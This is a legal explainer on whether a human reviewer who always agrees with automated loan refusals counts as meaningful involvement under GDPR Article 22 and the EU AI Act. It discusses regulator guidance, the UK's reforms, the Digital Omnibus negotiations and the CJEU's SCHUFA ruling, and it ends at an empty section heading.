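# Rubber-stamp human review under GDPR Article 22 and the EU AI Act

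## The two EU rules and the problem of the reviewer who always agrees

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications. Whenever the software proposes a refusal, an employee has to confirm it before the bank sends the letter. The employee confirms every refusal.

Two EU laws raise the question of whether an employee like this one counts as a human check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on personal data, restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive uses.

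The override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects, is zero here. That alone proves little, because an employee who studied every file and agreed with the software each time would have the same rate as one who never opened a file. Token review, or rubber-stamping, is a human step that exists on paper but has no real influence on the outcome. Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, competence and information to change a decision actually weighs the case before the decision takes effect. A reviewer can slip from real review into token review without intending to, through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or more than it deserves.

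The same problem now arises outside offices with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files. Before some of these actions, the agent may show its user an approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse the action. A user who accepts every prompt behaves much like the bank's employee, although the two laws may treat the user and the employee quite differently.

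### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). In the GDPR's terms, the person concerned is the data subject, and whoever decides why and how to process the personal data is the controller. In the example, the loan applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller.

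Three conditions must hold together:

- There is a decision about the data subject.
- It rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as a person's economic situation or performance at work.
- It has a legal effect on the data subject, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the regulation's best guide to its meaning is the preamble. *Recital 71* (DATUREX) mentions automatically refusing an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. It also says that a decision "may include a measure", so the article can apply even if the controller never issued anything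 resembling a formal ruling.

The bank's refusal is plainly a decision, and it is close to the recital's example of a significant effect, so the only dispute is over the word "solely". European regulators have held since 2017 that a token review leaves a decision solely automated. They therefore reject the most literal reading of "without human intervention", the phrase Ireland's Data Protection Commission uses to explain automated processing to the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. On that reading, any click by any employee would be enough to stop a decision from being solely automated.

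Whether the employee's confirmation counts as human involvement matters because Article 22 applies either fully or not at all. If it counts, the article does not apply, however heavily the employee relied on the score. The bank still has other GDPR duties, but it does not have to qualify for one of the article's exceptions or provide the safeguards the article requires. Controllers therefore have a strong incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process, and to choose the cheapest option, a reviewer who never disagrees.

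A bank that wants to automate its refusals openly can still do so in some cases. Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision on three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises it, and that law itself contains suitable protections.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

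Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must itself provide safeguards. Under Article 22(3), reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, these must at least let data subjects obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) is stricter about special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A permitted automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and again with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern a child and mentions a right to an explanation that Article 22 does not contain.

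Article 22 thus involves humans at two different points. Meaningful human involvement before a decision takes effect puts the decision outside the article. Human intervention under Article 22(3) comes afterwards, at the request of a person whom a permitted automated decision has already affected. The bank cannot answer a complaint about the missing involvement by pointing to an appeals desk, because the desk is a safeguard for automated decisions that one of the three exceptions already allows.

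Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR also require controllers to disclose any automated decision-making covered by Article 22, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its significance and likely consequences. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo reports that a controller claiming trade secrecy must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

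These duties are less effective when human review is only a token step, because a bank that sincerely regards its employee's click as a human decision will also conclude that it has no automated decision to disclose. The applicant receives a letter that looks like a person wrote it and has little reason to suspect otherwise. According to Rijo, most people who discover an automated decision do so through their right of access under Article 15, and the answer to an access request depends on how the controller has classified its own process.

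There is also an old dispute about whether Article 22(1) is a right or a prohibition. It is worded as a right, which might suggest that a controller may automate decisions freely until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU data protection authorities that issued joint guidance before the GDPR applied, read it as a prohibition, so the controller may not automate the decision unless an exception applies, even if the data subject never complains. The prohibition gives far more protection to the loan applicant who does not know about the software, because she would not know to object.

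The idea predates the GDPR. A French law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that involved an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing, and in 1995 Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC extended the principle to significant decisions of all kinds. Article 15, as reproduced by Better Regulation, covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or reliability, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing in general, including profiling.

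### The AI Act and its cast

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as product-safety law regulates products. A system intended for certain uses must meet requirements before it goes on the market, and those who use it have further duties.

The European Commission's page for *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If the bank bought its scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer; a bank that built the software itself is both. The overseer is the natural person whom the deployer assigns to watch over the system. In the example that would be the employee, provided they have the competence, training, authority and support listed on the European Commission's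 page for *Article 26*.

Oversight duties attach only to high-risk AI systems. Article 6, on the European Commission's page for *Article 6*, has two routes into that class. One is for AI in regulated products: the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass an assessment by a third party. The other is for stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas:

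- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, under essential services, so it covers the bank's software. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption.

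A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by writing a human step into the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The draft's one qualification is that the kind and degree of human involvement may help to show that a system's task really is procedural or preparatory.

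The two laws differ most sharply in whether they look at human involvement in a single decision or human oversight of the whole system. Under the GDPR, a human must have taken part in a particular decision about a particular person, and sufficient involvement takes that decision outside Article 22. The AI Act requires that people can oversee the system, or that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", as the European Commission's page for *Article 14* puts it. A provider that ensures this has met one requirement, and the system stays high-risk.

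The answers can differ. Suppose the bank's software shows the reasons for each score, flags doubtful cases and lets the employee reverse any proposal, but the employee ignores all of this and clicks to accept. The provider may have done everything that Article 14 requires, and the refusals may still be solely automated decisions under Article 22. The reverse can happen when a system displays only a number but a conscientious employee rereads every application from scratch. The refusals are then human decisions, though the system may well fail Article 14.

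Compliance with one law therefore does not establish compliance with the other. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the 2026 amended version published by EUR-Lex, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow provisions on the use of personal data. The laws also differ in what applicants must be told. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer of an Annex III system to tell people that they are subject to its use, even if the system only assists in a decision, so a bank could not avoid giving that notice by insisting that its employee decides.

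### Who interprets the rules

National data protection authorities, such as Ireland's, enforce the GDPR and take complaints from data subjects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, issues common guidance. It replaced the Article 29 Working Party when the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018. That day, it endorsed the Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, which had been adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Most discussion of token review starts from these guidelines, but they do not bind courts.

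The AI Act is enforced mainly by national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks whether goods on sale meet safety rules. People affected by a system may complain to them. Most breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is taking on more of the enforcement work. Under the 2026 amendment, it alone supervises, with some exceptions, AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or group developed both. An agent sold by the company that trained its model would normally fit that description. A separate business that deploys the agent stays under national supervision.

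A bank can therefore face two authorities over the same employee, each applying its own law. Both must follow the Court of Justice, which alone can give an interpretation of EU law that binds all member states, usually when a national court refers a question to it. In its leading judgment on Article 22, the SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score.

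### What applies in December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR is in force and has applied since May 2018. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and among other things tried to move Article 22 away from the reading of it as a prohibition. That half of the package has not become law. When the law firm NautaDutilh reviewed it, in NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had settled its position on the data rules and negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. Until they conclude, the existing text governs. (The United Kingdom has gone its own way: since 5 February 2026 its version of the GDPR has permitted most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.)

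The Council adopted the AI half of the package on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amending regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under Annex I. The preamble gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, with the high-risk duties as an exception.

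The postponement covers the classification rules in Article 6, the design duty in Article 14 and the deployer's duty in Article 26 to assign competent overseers. For now, the bank employee's review falls under the GDPR. The AI Act does already require providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended Article 4 does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems from the oversight duties if they are already on the market or in service when those duties start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble to the amendment applies this by type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later units of the same unchanged design. Scoring software that a bank first bought in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for as long as its design did not change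 significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

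## What regulators count as real human involvement

The GDPR does not define human involvement. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, 2017), from the European regulators' Article 29 Working Party, explain why one click by an employee is not enough. The passage on this is less than a page long, and the Spanish and Dutch authorities have since built more detailed advice on it.

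### The Working Party's test

The passage first defines a solely automated decision literally, as one in which no human takes part in the decision process. It then gives an example that falls outside Article 22, in which a system produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision.

The Working Party says a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". In its example, a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", and the decisions still count as solely automated. The example doesn't depend on deceit, although the word "fabricating" suggests it. If a bank appoints a reviewer in good faith but later lets the job become mere clicking, its decisions are solely automated too.

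For a review to count, the controller must ensure that it is meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer can have authority without competence, or the reverse. A branch manager may be free to overturn a credit score without understanding it, while the analyst who built the scoring model understands it but has no say over loans. The bank can make sure the reviewer has both when it fills the post. But a reviewer may consider all the relevant data in one file and not in the next, so a job description or training certificate can't prove that this was done.

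The guidelines do not directly address a reviewer who always agrees with the system. The better reading is that such a reviewer still has "actual influence on the result" if the outcome really depended on their judgment. The conditions about authority, competence and data all concern how the reviewer works, and the Working Party sets no minimum override rate. Both points weigh against reading the phrase as a test of outcomes, which an employee who never changes a refusal would automatically fail. A very low override rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the investigation has to examine evidence other than the rate itself.

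The guidelines also leave unclear how far the reviewer must look beyond the machine's output. They compare two online loan applications. In one, a human decides based on a machine-produced profile, and the decision is not solely automated. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the result "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The human in the loan example seems to have only the profile, whereas the reviewer in the earlier example also weighed other factors. The condition about relevant data favours the stricter view that the reviewer must consider other factors, because an employee who sees only a score has nothing to weigh it against.

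The Working Party also says that a controller should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment. This is the risk analysis a controller must carry out before starting high-risk processing, and the duty to do one covers more than Article 22 does. Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR requires an assessment for systematic and extensive evaluations of people on which significant decisions are "based", without the word "solely", and the Working Party concludes that this includes decisions that are not wholly automated. So a bank that is certain its employee's review takes it outside Article 22 still has to describe that review in the assessment. An authority can later compare the description with the system's logs.

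Controllers often say they have too many cases for a person to examine each one. The Working Party accepts that this happens, and gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job. It suggests that the employer openly automate the first sift under the contract exception, if it can show that this is necessary, rather than make human review less thorough. A controller with no exception available can either drop the plan or make the process no longer fully automated by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention".

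The WP251 guidelines are not legally binding. Their cover page describes the Working Party as an "independent European advisory body", and the EDPB's later endorsement did not change their legal status. An authority can fine a bank for breaching Article 22, but not for departing from WP251. In practice, however, the authority investigating the bank belongs to the EDPB, so a bank that interprets Article 22 differently should expect to have to defend its interpretation in court.

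### From a principle to a list of checks

"Authority", "competence" and "relevant data" are still abstract terms for someone designing a review desk. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the WP251 passage and sets out more concrete criteria for judging a person's part in a decision. It uses "competence" for the power to change the outcome, which the Working Party calls "authority". The criteria are rephrased below as questions about a reviewer.

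| Matter | Question | The AEPD's example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can the reviewer change the outcome? | A prison officer must carry out a parole decision and can alter neither it nor the risk prediction behind it |
| Training | Can the reviewer judge the decision, and do they know the system's limits? | Disputing an automated diagnosis takes a professional in the relevant medical specialty |
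| Freedom to disagree | Does anything discourage or punish disagreement? | The organisation limits how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or disputing one harms the reviewer |
| Timing | Can the reviewer step in before the decision is applied? | Someone is about to board a flight or enter a gym, and the effect comes too soon |
| Information | Does the reviewer know the person's data, how it was collected, what the system left out and what the consequences are? | None given |
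| Tools | Can the reviewer open and analyse the information in the format the system uses? | None given |
| Time | Is there enough time for each decision? | A reviewer has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day |
| Monitoring | Does anyone keep checking that reviewers are diligent? | Reviewers defer to the system and hardly ever question it |

The question about time is the easiest to check from outside. The reviewer in the AEPD's example has 10,000 pages to read in a day, or about 21 pages a minute over eight hours. The AEPD sets no minimum number of minutes, and a single figure would make little sense for both a one-page form and a hundred-page report. But anyone with the staffing figures can calculate the time available for each case. If a bank employee has to confirm 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, each gets two minutes at most, and if a file takes ten minutes to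 read, the employee cannot have read most of them. Enough time does not prove that a review was real, because the employee may have spent it on something else.

Freedom to disagree is harder to judge, because an organisation can put pressure on a reviewer without giving an order. The AEPD points out that an organisation's investment in a system can discourage people from questioning it. The design of a form could have a similar effect, for example if the bank's employee had full formal authority to reverse a refusal but had to write a justification to do so, and could confirm the refusal with a click.

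The AEPD's information requirements go furthest. A reviewer must be able to learn about contextual data that the automated decision ignored and any other data they consider necessary for the case. This partly settles what WP251 left unclear, since a reviewer allowed to see only the system's inputs and score would not meet the AEPD's standard.

The AEPD recommends that controllers continuously review the decision process, in some cases with more than one person supervising. This is because reviewers and their supervisors may come to treat the machine as an authority, which is a form of automation bias.

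The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a draft for consultation in March 2025 and its guidance on 23 July. The draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on WP251, scientific literature, some court decisions and the experience of AP staff, who also discussed the draft with other European authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists the draft's four chapters: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance.

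Most of the AEPD's criteria concern the reviewer and their working conditions, while three of the four Dutch chapters concern the system and organisation around the reviewer. The difference matters because even a bank with a capable and willing reviewer would have more to check. Under technology and design, it would check whether the reviewer's screen shows the applicant's circumstances or just the word "refuse". Under process, it would check whether the refusal letter waits for the reviewer or goes out automatically. Under governance, someone has to be responsible for noticing if the reviewer has not disagreed with the software in a year.

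The final guidance applies to controllers in every sector that use algorithms for decisions with legal or significant effects, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. It also adopts the stricter standard that human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm never received as inputs. A bank employee who checks only that the software read the application form correctly would not meet this standard.

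PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations that responded to the consultation considered meaningful intervention impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people cannot understand. Several pointed to explainable AI, a set of techniques for producing reasons for a system's output. Others asked how to review outputs that are not scores, such as images or texts.

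The objection implies that decisions made with some systems are solely automated no matter who signs them, which is probably too strong. A loan officer can disagree with a model without understanding it, by reading the file, reaching their own view and then comparing it with the score. But this takes most of the work that the software was supposed to save, and it is possible only where a person could have made the decision unaided. The objection is strong where the model finds patterns in thousands of transactions, more than any employee could read.

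### Why an appeal cannot replace the earlier review

The Spanish and Dutch authorities both call the review before a decision "human intervention", but in Article 22(3) of the GDPR the phrase means a safeguard that applies after the decision. Using the same term for both can lead people to assume, mistakenly, that a good appeals procedure makes up for a poor review.

The Working Party's standard is, if anything, higher for the later reviewer than for the first. The later reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision. They should also make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new from the data subject, whose own account the first reviewer often lacked.

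An appeal helps only the people who ask for one. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applications in a month and 30 applicants request human intervention. Even if the bank handles all 30 perfectly, no one has looked at the other 970. Applicants who believe that a person made the decision are unlikely to request intervention. The appeal also comes after the decision has taken effect, when the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. The AEPD therefore looks for an opportunity to intervene before the controller applies the decision to the individual.

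A bank that relies on the contract exception also cannot refuse a request for human intervention by saying that an employee already clicked "confirm". If that click was only a token review, no human has yet looked at the applicant's case, while a real review would have made the exception unnecessary.

### A prohibition, or a right to be invoked

The legal consequences of a token review depend on whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that data subjects must invoke, which has long been disputed. If it is a prohibition, a bank with a token reviewer and no exception to rely on has broken the law with every significant refusal since the process began. If it is a right, the bank has not breached Article 22 until somebody objects, and it can then give that one person a proper review.

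Businesses have an obvious interest in reading Article 22 as a right to be invoked rather than a prohibition. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), an industry-backed think tank, was among those who replied when the Working Party invited comments on its draft in late 2017, in *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017). There is a serious textual case for this reading. Article 22(1) gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to" a decision, and it is in the chapter on data subjects' rights, next to rights such as access and erasure that people exercise by making a request. By contrast, the GDPR's drafters wrote an explicit ban in Article 9, which states that processing special categories of data "shall be prohibited". A practical objection to a prohibition is that it also applies to decisions nobody minds, including quick approvals that customers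 would prefer to a week's wait for a loan officer.

The Working Party's main textual evidence for a prohibition is Recital 71, which says such decision-making "should be allowed" where law authorises it, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. That wording would be odd if it were already allowed by default. The Working Party also argued that a prohibition fits the provision's purpose because it protects people automatically.

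The structure of the GDPR supports reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition more strongly than the recital does. Article 21 contains a right to object and sets out how it works. The controller must explicitly tell people about the right and, after an objection, must stop processing unless it can show compelling grounds. Article 22(1) has nothing comparable. If it were only a right that people had to invoke, the safeguards would also apply strangely. A bank that obtained explicit consent would have to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision under Article 22(3), while a bank with no consent, contract or legal authority would owe neither under that paragraph and could wait for objections.

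The Working Party answered the practical objection by noting that the prohibition covers only decisions with serious effects and has exceptions even for those. This is only a partial answer, because the contract exception applies only when the automated decision is necessary, and the Working Party reads that requirement strictly. A decision does not qualify if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal, so a bank that could afford more loan officers may struggle to meet the test. The Court of Justice has since adopted the prohibition reading in its SCHUFA ruling, so a controller in the EU can no longer safely rely on the alternative reading.

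### The United Kingdom's definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has since changed the answer to this dispute by statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the change as a move from prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

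The same reform wrote the Working Party's central idea into law. Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament used identical words for police and other law enforcement bodies in section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018. British courts must therefore apply a test that, in the EU, appears in non-binding guidelines. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" also limits when the involvement can happen, since someone who looks at a refusal a week later had no part in making it.

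The statute does not define "meaningful". Article 22A adds only that anyone assessing human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets the government declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future minister could use this power to tighten the test, or to approve a procedure that WP251 would treat as a token gesture.

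The rest is left to the regulator, the ICO, which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers how an organisation can tell whether its processing falls within Article 22A and what safeguards it must then provide. ("ADM" is the ICO's shorthand for solely automated decisions with significant effects.) Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* lists the draft's three conditions: a system is making a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and there is no meaningful human involvement. The ICO proposes to define "decision" broadly. Under its earlier guidance, a process was not solely automated if someone weighed up and interpreted the machine's result before applying it, which is much the same as the Working Party's view.

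Practice still varies after eight years of guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), prepared to accompany the draft, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, the law firm Freeths advises clients to check whether their human review is meaningful in practice or whether the process is "effectively automated end to end".

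Whether human involvement counts as real now matters less in Britain than in the EU. A British bank can usually automate its loan refusals openly if it provides safeguards, which include informing applicants about the automated decision, hearing their representations and offering them human intervention. Strict limits remain for special categories of data. The bank therefore has less reason to employ someone to rubber-stamp refusals, though it can still avoid having to provide these safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

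### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission tried to loosen the EU rule in its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may take such decisions where one of the three existing grounds applies. Because the grounds would have stayed, this rewording mattered less than a change to the contract ground, which would have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

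The proposal would have overturned the Working Party's strict approach to necessity where a human could decide instead. The bank could have removed its employee, automated its refusals under the contract ground and offered human intervention to applicants who asked. This is arguably more honest than a token review, because applicants would at least learn that the decision was automated. But those who did not appeal would lose any chance of a real review before the refusal. The proposal did not define "solely", so controllers without a contract, consent or legal authority would still have faced the same question about token review.

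The member states did not want the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. On 20 February 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council of the EU circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) for discussion a week later. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the "architecture of Article 22", along with a new definition of personal data. The Brussels news service Agence Europe concluded in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* that the compromise had removed all substance from the Commission's plan to revise the GDPR.

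Negotiations among the governments went on for another eight months, mostly over other matters such as cookies and trade secrets. On 7 October their ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they adopted a 179-page negotiating mandate (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the mandate, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, pseudonymisation, and the use of sensitive data for biometric verification and AI training, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the deletion in February, but a summary is weak evidence about the exact wording of a single article and does not rule out a smaller amendment.

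The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does.

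## The SCHUFA ruling: when relying on a score makes the score a decision

Until the EU agrees on a new text, the meaning of Article 22 depends on how the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the current one. Its first opportunity to do so was case C-634/21 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court decided the case on 7 December in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved.

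### The refused loan and the question from Wiesbaden

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. It holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. A score estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the others have (paragraph 14).

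A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers "made the actual contractual decisions" (paragraph 16), which would have put SCHUFA outside Article 22.

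The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court doubted SCHUFA's defence because the score normally determines whether and how a business will contract with someone (paragraph 22). It also saw that OQ might get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score (paragraph 23).

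They therefore asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself a solely automated decision when the business receiving it "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The quoted phrase comes from their question (paragraph 27), not from the GDPR.

### How the Court reached its answer

The Court took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, beginning with whether there was a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the term broadly because the article covers acts with legal or significant practical effects and because Recital 71 includes measures in it (paragraphs 44 and 45). In paragraph 46 the Court concluded that a decision can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

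The Court dealt with the word "solely" in a single paragraph, paragraph 47. It treated the condition as met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from the Wiesbaden court described it as automated. At this step the Court considered only how SCHUFA produced the score, not whether a bank employee later read the file.

The Court considered the bank's behaviour when assessing whether the score had significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48). The Court held that such a score affects the person at least significantly, and that producing it is itself a decision where it plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit (paragraphs 49 and 50).

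The Court then tested this result against the purpose of the article. SCHUFA's defence amounted to treating the score as preparation and the lender's answer as the only decision. The Court said this would create a risk of circumventing Article 22 when three parties are involved (paragraph 61). The agency would not have to qualify for an exception or provide safeguards, even though lenders drew strongly on its score (paragraph 62). The person would also have trouble getting an explanation, as the Wiesbaden judges had described, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender generally could not (paragraph 63).

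The court held in paragraph 73 that a credit agency makes an automated individual decision when it automatically produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Article 22(1) prohibits such decisions (paragraph 52), so the agency must qualify for one of the exceptions. If it relies on a national law, the safeguards must include a right to human intervention by the controller (paragraph 66). SCHUFA had left human judgment to its customers, but under the ruling it might have to provide human intervention itself.

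### What the Court left undecided

The CJEU did not define "draws strongly". It held that refusal in almost all cases was enough, which was the situation the Wiesbaden court had described, but did not say whether refusal in 80% or 60% of cases would be. Eleven days after the ruling, Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, pointed out that it was still unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove this in practice.

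The judgment also sets no standard for a human reviewer and has no equivalent of WP251's conditions on authority, competence and relevant data. The Court did not establish whether anyone at the lender had looked at OQ's application. It also did not decide whether the lender's refusal was itself a solely automated decision, a possibility it raised in paragraph 63 only for the sake of argument.

The ruling did not even settle whether SCHUFA's own scoring was lawful. Section 31 of the German data protection act sets conditions for the "use" of credit scores, and the Wiesbaden judges doubted whether it could authorise producing them (paragraph 25). The CJEU sent that question back to them, warning that if the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would automatically be breaching the prohibition (paragraphs 71 and 72).

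### A wide and a narrow reading

On the wide reading, Article 22 still covers a decision with a human final step if the organisation relies heavily enough on the machine. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this view, saying that even if people at the banks were involved, they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions, which was enough for the Court. On the narrow reading, the ruling applies only to three-party scoring, in which one company makes a score and another acts on it. An organisation that makes its own scores would then face only the older question of whether its human involvement is meaningful.

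The wide reading has some support in the text. In paragraphs 48 to 50, the Court made no exception for a bank where an employee signs the refusal. It was also concerned about circumvention, which would remain possible if a signature at the lender were enough to make the score merely preparatory again. But the Court had no finding before it that employees took part, so it cannot have ruled on the legal effect of their participation. It also assessed whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing by looking at how the score was calculated. Heavy reliance on the score mattered because it made the score's effect significant. The Court never said that such reliance made a human decision at the bank automated.

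The narrow reading fits the Court's wording better. Paragraphs 50 and 61 are limited to circumstances such as those of the case, and the holding mentions a credit agency and a third party. The gap described in paragraph 63 also arises only when two companies are involved, because a bank that calculates its own scores knows how it did so.

The narrow reading depends on the boundary between two companies, which can be arbitrary. In a case before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order business could get credit information from an outside agency or from one in its own corporate group. If it had turned the group's agency into an internal department, its customers would have noticed no difference, but on the narrow reading the SCHUFA ruling would no longer have applied. The ruling's broad notion of a decision, in paragraphs 44 to 46, also does not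 depend on the number of companies.

A third position, taken in Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, is that Article 22 does not apply if a person at the bank makes the final decision after real reflection. That is a reasonable account of the bank's own refusal. It is less convincing for the agency's score, because the Court asked how much the score determined the outcome, not how carefully anyone had thought about it. A loan officer can think carefully about every file and still treat a low score as close to conclusive.

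The Court therefore decided only what the narrow reading describes. The argument for the wide reading is still serious, because the Court could later apply its broad notion of a decision to a score made in-house. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority was already observing that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare the basis for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

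### Two banks using the same score

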